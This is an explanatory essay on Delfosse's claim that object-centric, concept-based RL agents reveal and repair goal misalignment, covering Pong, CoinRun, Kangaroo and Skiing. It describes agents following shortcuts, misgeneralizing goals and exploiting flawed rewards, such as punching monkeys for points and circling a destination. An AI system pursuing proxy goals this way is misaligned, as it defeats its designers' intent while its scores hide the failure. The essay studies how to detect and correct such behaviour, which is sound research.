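# Quentin Delfosse's argument that object-centric interpretability reveals and corrects goal misalignment

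## What Delfosse claims

Quentin Delfosse, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues that game-playing neural networks often pick the right action for the wrong reason, and that people can find and correct such errors in agents that base their decisions on named objects and the relations between them. He began his doctorate at the Technical University of Darmstadt in 2020, and by October 2026, when he published *JAXtari* with Emunds and colleagues (2026), he had moved to Google Intrinsic AI Research. Google describes Intrinsic as an industrial robotics software business. Nearly all of Delfosse's work is co-authored, most of it within Kristian Kersting's machine learning group at Darmstadt, so the position is as much the group's as his.

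### The terms

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step *t*, it receives a description of its situation, the state *s*ₜ, and takes an action *a*ₜ. The environment then returns a number, the reward *r*ₜ, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward is a point won or lost, and a very simple policy would be "move up whenever the ball is above the paddle".

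A deep agent is an agent whose policy is a neural network that takes screen pixels as input. In the Darmstadt experiments, the input is typically the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The games come from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard collection of Atari 2600 games for training and testing agents. Delfosse likes ALE partly because professional developers made its games for human players, which keeps researchers from designing a test that suits their own method.

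Two policies that take the same actions throughout training earn the same return, even if they rely on different cues, so training does not favour the one a person would call sensible. This allows shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that goes with success in training but is not what the task is about. For example, a network playing a road-crossing game has learned a shortcut if it reacts to the colour of the cars rather than their position.

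An importance map marks the parts of an input that most affected a network's decision. On a frame of Pong, it might highlight the ball and both paddles. An object-centric representation describes the same frame as a list of objects with properties, such as "ball, at x = 80, y = 102". A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a model to decide only from human-understandable concepts. For example, a bird classifier might first compute wing colour and beak shape, then pick the species from those values alone. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) write this as two successive functions, *g*: *x* → *c* from the raw input to the concepts and *f*: *c* → *y* from the concepts to the output. Anything that influences *y* must pass through *c*, where a person can inspect it.

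With these terms the argument comes down to four premises.

### 1. Deep agents learn shortcuts

Delfosse's premise is that current reinforcement learning (RL) agents consistently learn shortcuts, and his research page at TU Darmstadt is titled *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*. In the 2025 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, he, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues describe this as "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons, regardless of the algorithm".

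Delfosse's papers differ on how many deep agents are misaligned or learn shortcuts, and how often. In the 2024 paper, deep agents are "prone to" a range of troubles, and a shortcut "can occur" in Pong, where the agents turned out to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, wrote without qualification that deep agents "rely on shortcut learning", and by 2025 the wording was "consistently" and "systematically". Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, which Delfosse co-wrote, returned to "often misaligned". "Often" is easier to defend, because "consistently" needs evidence from many games and training methods, not just a single well-studied game.

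### 2. A shortcut is a misaligned goal

In the 2024 paper, goal misalignment occurs when an agent optimizes a "side-goal" that agrees with the designer's "target goal" during training but not at test time. Delfosse and colleagues call this problem "an RL instantiation of the shortcut learning problem". In Pong, the target goal is to return the ball past the opponent, and the side-goal is to stay level with the opponent's paddle. As long as the opponent tracks the ball, an agent that pursues the side-goal also achieves the target goal.

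Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) wrote in *HackAtari* that reinforcement learning researchers call such shortcut behaviour goal misgeneralization, and they set Pong beside CoinRun, the best-known example of it. The term comes from Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who reserve it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". Delfosse's own definition does not require the agent to stay competent in unfamiliar situations.

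This premise differs in kind from the claim that agents learn shortcuts. An experiment can show that a policy depends on a certain cue, but whether that dependence amounts to having a goal depends on what "goal" means, which the 2024 paper settles by definition. Delfosse later makes a weaker claim with Blüml and colleagues, describing misalignment as a failure to "learn to select actions for the right reasons", which could be true of an agent with no goals.

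### 3. Maps of important pixels do not show it

Delfosse writes on his research page that "Heatmaps are not enough". His first complaint is that many explanation methods are unfaithful, meaning that the picture they produce does not match what the network computes. The second, which matters more here, is that even an accurate heatmap is too coarse. Delfosse and colleagues write that it marks an input as important "without indicating why this element is important".

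Suppose one Pong agent compares its paddle with the ball and uses the opponent's position only to aim, while another compares its paddle with the opponent's and mostly ignores the ball. A map of what influences each agent's choices could highlight all three objects for both. The map would not be wrong about the second agent, since the opponent's paddle does affect its choices. The error comes from the person reading the map, who sees the expected objects highlighted and assumes the expected reason.

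Delfosse concludes that a black-box network should be tested by changing the game and seeing where the agent fails. *HackAtari* calls environment variations "necessary" for detecting such misalignments, and the 2025 paper calls altering the environment "the only way" to exhibit a deep agent's shortcuts explicitly. This stronger claim doesn't follow from the failure of importance maps, which is evidence only about methods that score regions of the input. Ruling out methods that examine a network's internal activations would take a separate argument.

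### 4. Object and relation concepts let people see it and repair it

Delfosse and colleagues claim, in the list of contributions that opens the 2024 paper, that their agent's readable structure helps people identify unknown misalignments and lets them intervene. The agent, called the Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent (SCoBot), turns the screen into a list of objects, computes relational concepts from them (named quantities such as the vertical distance between ball and paddle), and chooses its action with a decision tree over those quantities.

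In Skiing, another Atari game, the tree selects "right" in one situation because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A reader can check whether that reason fits the goal of the game. An importance map would have highlighted the skier and the flag without showing how the distance between them determined the action.

A neural network that receives a list of objects can still combine them in ways nobody can follow, so the SCoBot method trains a small network first and then converts it into a decision tree. Repair also depends on the bottleneck, because the list of objects is the only path from the screen to the action. If a person deletes the opponent from the list, the agent can no longer use the opponent's position. People can also add a reward computed from the concepts, such as one for getting closer to a flag.

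This approach assumes that people have supplied the right concepts. The designers choose the relational functions in advance, and a person has to judge which concepts are irrelevant. Delfosse and colleagues concede that their object lists do not capture the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*, whose walls an agent has to navigate around.

### "Must" and "can"

The claims for the 2024 work are stronger in the talk and poster than in the paper. The slides of the NeurIPS talk, which bear the paper's title and the names of Wolfgang Stammer and Kristian Kersting, begin and end with the sentence "RL agents must rely on human understandable concepts". The conference poster by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues has almost the same sentence, with "utilize" in place of "rely on", and describes the shortcuts of deep agents as "undetectable". In the paper, the authors "provide evidence" for the benefits of concept-based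 models and describe the models' "potential" to help experts understand and regularize an agent. They conclude that concept-based policies "can, in principle, lead to competitive agents".

Some of the difference between the paper's claim and the slide's comes from condensing a paper into a slide, but the claims also differ in content and need different evidence. The weak version is that readable concepts help people find and fix some shortcuts, and one clear case where they did so supports it. The strong version is that such concepts are necessary, and it would be refuted by one agent that reliably pursues the intended goal without them. The slide's "must" could also mean that if people are to read an agent's reasons, those reasons must be in terms people understand, which is nearly a truism. The slide's claim is interesting only if "must" means that agents need such concepts to behave as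 intended.

Delfosse's later papers do not hold to the strong version. In 2025 he, Blüml and colleagues found that "while object-centricity helps, it alone is insufficient" for coping with simpler versions of a game, although a section heading in the same paper calls human inductive bias "crucial" for aligned agents. (An inductive bias is a built-in assumption that shapes what a system learns, such as the assumption that the world consists of objects.) The 2026 paper with Ye and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with the slides, because it uses logical rules only to pretrain the agent. The finished agent is an ordinary neural network that works from pixels, and the paper reports that this pretraining reduces misalignment. If so, human-understandable concepts may be valuable during training, but the agent need not use them to make decisions when it plays. Such an agent also lacks the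 readable reasons that the fourth premise is about.

### From readable agents to altered games

In 2023, Delfosse aimed to build an agent whose policy people could read, and the concern with misalignment came later. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presented NUDGE, an agent that chooses its actions by weighted logic rules. One rule, from a game with a key and a door, is roughly "go right if you do not have the key and the key is to your right."

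In NUDGE, a perception module turns the image into facts with probabilities, such as a 0.3 probability that two objects are close together. A reasoning module applies the weighted rules to those facts and derives a value for each rule's action. The agent converts these values into action probabilities and acts. The policy is meant to be interpretable, meaning people can read the rules, and explainable, meaning the system can score how much each input mattered to a single decision. The scores attach to named facts instead of pixels, so NUDGE already provided something like an importance map in words.

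The rules themselves come out of a search that a trained neural network guides. The search starts from very simple rules, adds one condition at a time, and scores each candidate rule *R* by how well its action probabilities agree with the network's over a set of game states *X*:

eval(*R*) = (1/*N*) Σ π_network(*s*) · π_*R*(*s*), summed over the states *s* in *X*,

where *N* is a normalizing term that keeps simple rules from scoring too well. The best candidates survive, and further training on the game tunes their weights. In hindsight the design has an odd feature. It treats a deep agent as a good guide to what the rules should be, and a year later the same group was arguing that deep agents are poor guides. If the network has learned a shortcut, this search will favour rules that reproduce the shortcut, though at least in a form people can read.

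In 2024 the emphasis moved to diagnosis. The SCoBot paper used a readable agent to uncover goal misalignment in Pong, and *HackAtari* (June 2024) supplied modified Atari games in which to look for other cases. The first SCoBot read objects from the game's memory, but in October Grandien and colleagues introduced a version that extracts them from raw pixels.

By 2025 the group relied mainly on altered games and had a clearer idea of which alterations to make. An agent's failure at a harder version of a game proves little, because people struggle with harder versions too. Delfosse and Blüml and colleagues therefore called for task simplifications, changes that should leave people's scores the same or better. They argued that an agent that does much worse after such a change had never learned the task. Delfosse now opens the mission statement on his university page with this finding, before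 mentioning building agents with human inductive biases.

*JAXtari* (October 2026) continues in that direction. It rebuilds Atari games from scratch so that researchers can change the rules in a few lines of code, whereas the earlier tool had to overwrite the console's memory. It also provides object lists alongside the pixels. Delfosse still works on making agents readable and repairable, too. In *Kintsugi*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), including Delfosse, store an agent's task knowledge as explicit entries. After a failure, a language model proposes corrections to single entries, and the system accepts a correction only if tests show an improvement and no loss on cases the agent already handled.

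## How an object-based agent exposed and corrected a shortcut in Pong

Delfosse's argument relies most on Pong, where he and his colleagues found the shortcut by reading a SCoBot's decision tree. They then checked the finding by altering the game and trained a new SCoBot that could not use the shortcut.

### From screen to action

A deep agent goes from the game state *s*ₜ to the action *a*ₜ in one step that is hard to read. A SCoBot takes three steps, and a person can inspect what passes between them:

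Ωₜ = ω(*s*ₜ), Γₜ = μ_*F*(Ωₜ), *a*ₜ = ρ(Γₜ).

The object extractor ω turns the latest frames into a list of objects, Ωₜ. In Pong the list contains the ball, the two paddles and the two score displays. Each entry gives the object's class, its position now and one step earlier, its size and its colour.

The relation extractor μ applies a fixed set of functions, *F*, to the objects on the list. Most calculate simple geometric quantities, such as distances and speeds. For example, D(Ball, Player).y is the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, and D(Enemy, Player).y is the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and that of the computer opponent, which the papers call the enemy. *F* can also include the identity function, which passes on a property unchanged, such as a paddle's vertical position. The resulting numbers form the vector of relational concepts, Γₜ.

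The action selector ρ starts as a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It learns from the game's reward through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that the group also used to train the deep agents in the comparison. A rule-extraction program then builds a decision tree that imitates the network's choices.

The imitation can be poor. Grandien and colleagues extracted rule sets from four networks that had learned Pong from exact object data. Pong scores are points won minus points lost, from −21 to 21. The networks scored between 14.6 and 19.0, and the rule sets between −15.8 and 15.0, depending on the size of the network and the number of concepts. If the tree plays the game, its conditions are the real reasons for its moves, but they may not be the network's reasons.

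Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and deep agents on nine Atari games, for 20 million frames each and with three random seeds. In Pong, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the deep agents 16.4, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human reference. On the paper's human-normalized scale, 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random), the SCoBots scored about 107 and the deep agents about 105. The researchers judge SCoBots to be at least on par with deep agents across the nine games.

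That verdict depends on how the games are configured. The main comparison uses the current version of the Atari environments, which sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random. In *Kangaroo*, deep agents averaged 790 under this setup and SCoBots averaged 2,777, but the same appendix table gives deep agents 13,297 under an older configuration. So the bottleneck did not hold SCoBots back in this comparison, but they may still score below a well-tuned deep agent.

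### What the tree contained

In the Pong tree, Delfosse and colleagues found a decision to move up based on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and they concluded that the agent was "largely ignoring the ball's position". However, the part of the tree printed on their conference poster also includes several conditions on the distance between ball and paddle, next to the one they flag as misalignment, D(Enemy, Player).y > 8. This part of the tree shows that the agent uses the opponent's paddle, but not how often the flagged condition decides the move.

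The game moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. To measure how closely, Delfosse and his co-authors let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the paddle every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6% and the Spearman rank correlation 99.5%. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height almost exactly from the height of the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be the better cue, because the ball flickers on the Atari's screen.

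Even with the full list of objects, this SCoBot, which had no human guidance, learned the shortcut instead of following the ball. Its readable tree gave the researchers a hypothesis about what it was doing. The deep agents had trained on the same game with the same correlation, so it was reasonable to suspect that they had learned the shortcut too.

### Hiding and freezing the opponent

The first test, *NoEnemy*, makes the opponent invisible while it keeps playing. Deep agents and unguided SCoBots that had trained on normal Pong fell to about the level of random play. Agents trained with DQN, another common algorithm, dropped similarly.

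This test shows that the agents need to see the opponent, but it is crude because removing the paddle creates a screen that was not in the network's training, and the network might fail for that reason alone. SCoBots have a similar problem. According to Grandien and colleagues, the relation extractor fills in zeros for an object it does not find, so conditions about the opponent may receive a misleading number.

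*LazyEnemy* is a better test. The opponent stays visible and plays, but it stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. Any single frame looks like ordinary Pong. The only change is that the opponent's height is no longer linked to the ball's height while the agent has to catch the ball. Delfosse and colleagues built this version for *HackAtari* by overwriting the console's memory. Two memory cells hold the opponent's position, but the game ignores changes to cell 50, so they had to overwrite cell 21 whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent.

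In *HackAtari*, PPO agents scored 16.0 on normal Pong but −12.6 on *LazyEnemy*, where the opponent freezes. Agents trained on *LazyEnemy* from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game is not too hard to learn. A few human players did poorly on both versions but no worse on the altered one, scoring −13.7 on normal Pong and −12.2 on *LazyEnemy*. The size of the PPO agents' drop is evidence of a shortcut, since an agent that tracked the ball would have little reason to lose more than 28 points.

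Blüml and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with six training algorithms and 200 million frames of training. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Algorithm | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

The scores of five of the six agents collapse. IMPALA's score barely changes, and the confidence intervals of its two scores overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10). IMPALA was also a weaker player than most to begin with. Still, its result shows that training on pixels in ordinary Pong does not always lead an agent to learn this shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that how IMPALA collects data and updates its policy may explain its robustness across games, but they did not test this.

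The scores also don't prove that the deep agents compute what the SCoBot's tree computes. Most of these agents score a few points above random play on *LazyEnemy*, which suggests that they still use the ball to some extent. A more direct check would be to freeze the opponent and record whether the agent's paddle moves to the opponent's height or to the ball's.

### Why the importance maps misled

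Before these tests, importance maps of the deep agents had looked reassuring, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

A hypothetical agent shows how the maps could look right while the agent was wrong. Suppose it moves its paddle towards the height *h* = *w*·*b* + (1 − *w*)·*e*, where *b* is the height of the ball, *e* is the height of the opponent's paddle, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. In normal Pong *b* and *e* are almost equal, so *h* is close to *b* for any *w*, and all weights earn nearly the same reward. Once the opponent freezes, the agent's aim is off by (1 − *w*) times the gap between *e* and *b*. With *w* = 0.2 and a gap of 50 pixels, the error is 40 pixels, so the paddle, which is only 16 pixels high, misses the ball. Yet for any *w* strictly between 0 and 1, both the ball and the opponent affect the decision, so a map can highlight both.

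Delfosse and colleagues conclude that their result casts doubt on both the faithfulness and the granularity of such maps. The Pong case supports the doubt about granularity much better than the doubt about faithfulness, because the opponent's paddle did matter to the agents.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) had reached a similar view of importance maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They tested explanations that people had drawn from maps of Atari agents by changing the state of the game, and the agents' behaviour often did not support those explanations. They advised using maps to generate hypotheses and then testing the hypotheses by experiment, which is how Delfosse's group used the SCoBot's tree.

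Researchers can also study a pixel network without importance maps. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) examined a network that plays the platform game CoinRun. They studied features in a hidden layer instead of raw pixels, and found some that responded to particular things such as coins and obstacles. When they edited the network's weights to make it blind to a certain kind of obstacle, the agent failed more often because of that obstacle.

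Mini, Grietzer, Sharma and colleagues (2023) went further in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They found eleven channels in a network that tracked the location of the cheese, the intended goal, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity of those channels. These two studies show that researchers can find meaningful parts inside a pixel network and change its behaviour through them, which counts against the Darmstadt group's claim that only altered games can expose a deep agent's shortcuts. However, neither study concerned Pong, and both took far more work than reading a tree.

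### Removing the opponent from the list

To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object list and trained a new agent. They call this pruning, and they call an agent that has had such help a guided SCoBot. The guided Pong agent kept positions, previous positions, distances along each axis and velocities. It also lost colours and several other concepts, so the opponent's removal is not the only difference between the two SCoBots.

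The guided agent averaged 17.5 on normal Pong, against 17.2 for the unguided one, so hiding the opponent did not measurably lower its score. According to Delfosse and his coauthors, an agent can win without seeing the opponent by playing steep shots that are hard to catch. But the fix also prevents the agent from aiming away from the opponent, which would be a sensible use of the opponent's position.

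The paper also mentions a narrower repair, stopping the distance function from comparing the two paddles. On its own this could fail, because the network can recover the distance by subtraction if the heights of both paddles remain among the concepts.

The guided agent also maintained its performance on *NoEnemy*, but this is weak evidence. Hiding the opponent changes neither how the opponent plays nor what input the agent receives, so the score can differ only by chance. *LazyEnemy* is a slightly harder test, since an opponent that moves differently will return the ball from different places. The paper presents its altered-game results in a chart and in the text, without a table of scores. Delfosse and colleagues have since included a version of Pong with a randomly moving opponent in *JAXtari*, which would test a repaired agent against a wider range of play.

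Another repair leaves the opponent on the list and adds a reward computed from the concepts, *R*exp = Σ α_g · *g*, where each *g* is a relational concept and α_g sets how strongly to reward or punish it. In Pong, the authors rewarded the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, mainly to speed up learning. An agent that starts out acting at random needs about 2,200 steps to win a point, and the extra reward cut that to about 820. They also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent.

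Deep agents could benefit from the same reward, since it does not depend on how the agent reads the screen. Training on *LazyEnemy*, which brought pixel-based PPO agents to 18.1 on that game, needs no object list either. So once people know about the shortcut, they have several ways to train it out. Pruning adds a guarantee that the agent cannot base a decision on an object removed from its input, provided that no other item on the list carries the same information.

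### Where the objects come from

OCAtari, the tool that supplied the original SCoBots with objects, extracts them from the game's memory and gives practically perfect data. The deep agents had to work from pixels, so the comparison was uneven. Outside a game, there is usually no such memory to read.

Delfosse and colleagues answer that other methods can learn to extract objects, and that they assumed a working extractor to study the reasoning that follows. They also tested SCoBots with 5% of detections missing, but only in the neural version, so the test gives no evidence about the decision tree, which is the part people are supposed to read.

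The end-to-end version by Grandien and colleagues is a fuller reply. Its extractor learns without labels to separate objects from the background, group them into classes by similarity and track them from frame to frame. In Pong, the best neural agent with this extractor scored 16.8, about the same as a deep agent. The best rule set scored 14.4, and the other three scored between −7.6 and −3.2. In Boxing, replacing exact object data with extracted data lowered the best rule set's score from 91.2 to 51.8. In Skiing, the extractor misclassified many trees as the player, and Grandien and colleagues did not train an agent on that game. They acknowledge that errors can accumulate from one stage to the next.

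In Pong, the extractor's main weakness was that it often missed the ball. This affects the score, and it could also encourage the shortcut that SCoBots are meant to expose. If the ball is the least reliably detected object, the agent has more reason to rely on the opponent's paddle instead.

### Who chooses the concepts

The agent also depends on people for its relational functions, though Delfosse and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose them. Related work has reduced the human labelling needed to teach an agent concepts that people have already chosen, but it doesn't settle which concepts to choose. *LICORICE*, a training method for concept-based agents, needs 500 or fewer human labels in three test environments and 5,000 or fewer in two harder ones, with no loss of performance. Its developers also tried vision-language models as labellers, which worked in some cases and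 were imperfect in others.

Someone also has to recognize a bad cue. The paper assumes a user with adequate knowledge and good intentions. That is a demanding assumption in Pong, because a player has good reasons to watch the opponent, and a reader could easily have accepted the condition in the tree as tactics. The researchers began to suspect it once they noticed how closely the opponent follows the ball. Human guidance can also do harm. It raised the SCoBots' average score from 1,055 to 2,411 in *Seaquest* but lowered it from 97.1 to 69.0 in *Boxing*.

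The group has since conceded part of this. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, including Delfosse, state that object-centric symbolic reasoning "does not break up correlations" like the one in Pong. They propose giving agents a model of what causes what in the game. They built COMET, a tool that looks for equations describing how the values in the game's memory change, and tried it on Pong.

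COMET correctly found the variables for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. But it also used the ball's vertical speed to explain the opponent's paddle movement, because the two usually match and that equation is simpler than the true rule. The equation was readable, but it was wrong for much the same reason as the SCoBot's tree. Dillies and colleagues suggest that a language model could pick the more plausible rule, or that the tool could change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's movement also changes.

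## Whether a learned shortcut is a misaligned goal

The Pong tests show that most of the agents rely on the opponent's paddle. Whether this is a misaligned goal depends partly on how the agents fail once that cue stops working.

### CoinRun and the original definition

Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and three colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021, calling it "objective robustness failure". *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the results on the forum LessWrong. The 2022 paper by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah. Under its definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the training reward *R*, the "intended objective", in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward, *R*′.

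Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out what it was pursuing, they made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

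They then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Adam Shimi noted in a comment on the LessWrong post that at 2%, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end only about a third as often as at 0%. Raising the share further reduced these failures more, but Shimi also pointed out that the agents died or got stuck more often as it rose.

Even an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a normally trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy of always heading right got it in 55.50%. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests it collected coins by accident. Langosco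 di Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent blind to it would, so it may have responded to the coin a little.

In the LessWrong discussion, Jacob Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. The post used "goal" in the sense of the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had aims because that helps make sense of its behaviour. It also called for a more rigorous definition.

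*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a policy's path τ through the game. *p*_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if an agent optimizing some reward produced it, and *p*_dev(τ) is its probability if a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions, did. Each is an average over many possible rewards or rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and *p*_agt is on average higher than *p*_dev. On simulated paths through a small grid, the method gave a path to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere. According to the paper, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

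### Two ways to lose a point in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues cite the 2021 version of this work for their definition of goal misalignment but leave out the condition that the agent stays capable. An invented example shows the effect of this omission. The ball is at height 150, the opponent's paddle has frozen at 40, and the agent's paddle starts at 100.

Agent A moves steadily to 40 and stops. It misses the ball by 110 pixels, but it has done what "match the opponent" requires. Agent B moves up and down at random because the opponent, its only useful cue, is now hidden. Both lose the point. By Langosco's definition, agent A has misgeneralized its goal but agent B has not, because it has lost a capability instead. By Delfosse's definition, both could count if each had learned in training to follow the opponent.

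The formal test separates A from B easily. Suppose A needs ten steps to reach 40 and can move up, down or stay at each step. Random play would produce A's path with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. An agent that pursues "match the opponent" and makes the right move nine times in ten would produce it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. But a device that follows the rule "move towards the opponent's paddle" with the same error rate fits the path equally well. So whether A counts as an agent with a goal depends on which devices and goals the comparison includes.

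The published evidence does not show whether the Pong agents behave like A or like B. Delfosse and colleagues report scores but not paddle movements. A near-random score when the opponent is hidden fits B, but it also fits an agent that would have matched the opponent had the opponent been visible. The frozen-opponent test is more informative, but A would lose there too. The SCoBot's tree is better evidence, because a reader can work out where the paddle will go whenever the condition comparing the two paddles decides the move. The deep agents have no such tree, so only a record of their paddle movements would settle the question.

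Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training would get it to do the task well. Pixel agents trained on the frozen-opponent game from the start learned to play it, but this does not show how quickly an agent trained on ordinary Pong would adapt.

Shah and colleagues are closer to Delfosse in another respect, because they do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to "desire" it. They even attribute misgeneralized goals to image classifiers, such as one that tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow. By that standard, following the opponent's paddle can also be a misgeneralized goal, as long as the agent does it consistently.

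### Kangaroo and the wrong reward

The agents in Pong and CoinRun learned something other than the intended goal even though the reward was correct, but in the Atari game *Kangaroo* the reward itself is flawed. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Delfosse and colleagues report that punching monkeys yields more total reward than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

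Langosco di Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how well the agent scores on the training reward. An agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something unintended, whereas an agent that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly. In *Kangaroo*, the unguided SCoBots reached about 91% of the human-normalized score without completing the level, so this is a case of reward misspecification.

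To repair the behaviour, the Darmstadt researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey. The paper describes this reward as based on distance to the joey, but the code in the appendix rewards movement along a fixed route. It rewards moving left on two of the four floors and right on the other two, and gives a fifth as much per pixel for moving up. The guided SCoBots completed the level in 100% of the evaluation and averaged 4,050 points, up from 2,777. The reward was not the only change, because they also had fewer concepts and could no longer punch while moving. As in Pong, a pixel agent could also train with the added reward.

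Rewards for progress can also produce unintended behavior. In *Skiing*, the group first added a reward based on the skier's distance to the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. The group had to add a second reward, for speed, to get it moving. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) recall an older experiment in which a bicycle-riding agent, rewarded for getting closer to its destination, circled it indefinitely. They prove, for a simple three-state example, that even a slight reward for an intermediate step can produce the worst possible policy if the agent can repeat the step easily but can reach the real goal only rarely. The *Kangaroo* reward avoids the simplest version of this problem because moving back along a floor subtracts as much reward as moving forward adds.

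### How widely to use the word

The 2024 paper lists "ill-defined reward" and goal misalignment as separate problems, with *Kangaroo* under the first and *Pong* under the second. But it also says that an ill-defined reward leads to "unaligned behavior", and its appendix describes the *Kangaroo* repair as realigning the agent.

Using "misalignment" broadly has good precedent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and says this can happen through goal misspecification or goal misgeneralisation. In both cases the training signal doesn't fully specify what the designers want, and a good score can hide the failure. Someone inspecting an agent may not know which problem to expect, so a tool that can reveal either is useful.

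The two problems need different remedies. More varied levels would not stop the *Kangaroo* agent from punching monkeys if punching earns the most points in all of them. In CoinRun, the agent is already rewarded only for getting the coin, so the designers have no mistake in the reward to correct. Adding a reward can sometimes help with a shortcut too, as it did in Pong when the group rewarded the agent for staying level with the ball. But the added reward in Pong made the right cue easier to learn, while in *Kangaroo* it had to outweigh the points for punching.

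A second objection is that calling a learned shortcut a "goal" may claim more than the behaviour supports. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a readable tree showed that an agent had learned to solve one fixed grid layout, not to find the goal or avoid the lava in general. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. This supports Delfosse's claim that readable policies expose such errors before anyone alters the game. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck has lost a capability, and "shortcut" would describe that without implying a goal.

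Experiments can partly settle whether a pixel agent has something worth calling a goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. If an agent has consistent preferences, it should be possible to give each object a score so that the agent picks A over B with probability σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although training had not required such consistency. So "goal" can be a useful summary of what a pixel agent does, at least in simple mazes.

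A test of this kind also has to measure competence separately. In the small mazes of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), even an agent acting at random usually reached some object before time ran out, but it needed 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent.

### Repairing CoinRun without object concepts

The simplest remedy for CoinRun is more varied training. Besides the result with 2% random coins, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. This works if somebody thinks to vary the coin's position, but they regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety as the core difficulty.

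Armstrong and colleagues tried to train an agent without using rewards from the altered levels. Their agent recorded images from 50 of these levels, and a proprietary algorithm compared the images with the training data to produce two hypotheses about the reward, "get the coin" and "go right". A person then picked the correct one from two example pictures. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%. They call CoinRun solved, which overstates the result, since their best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

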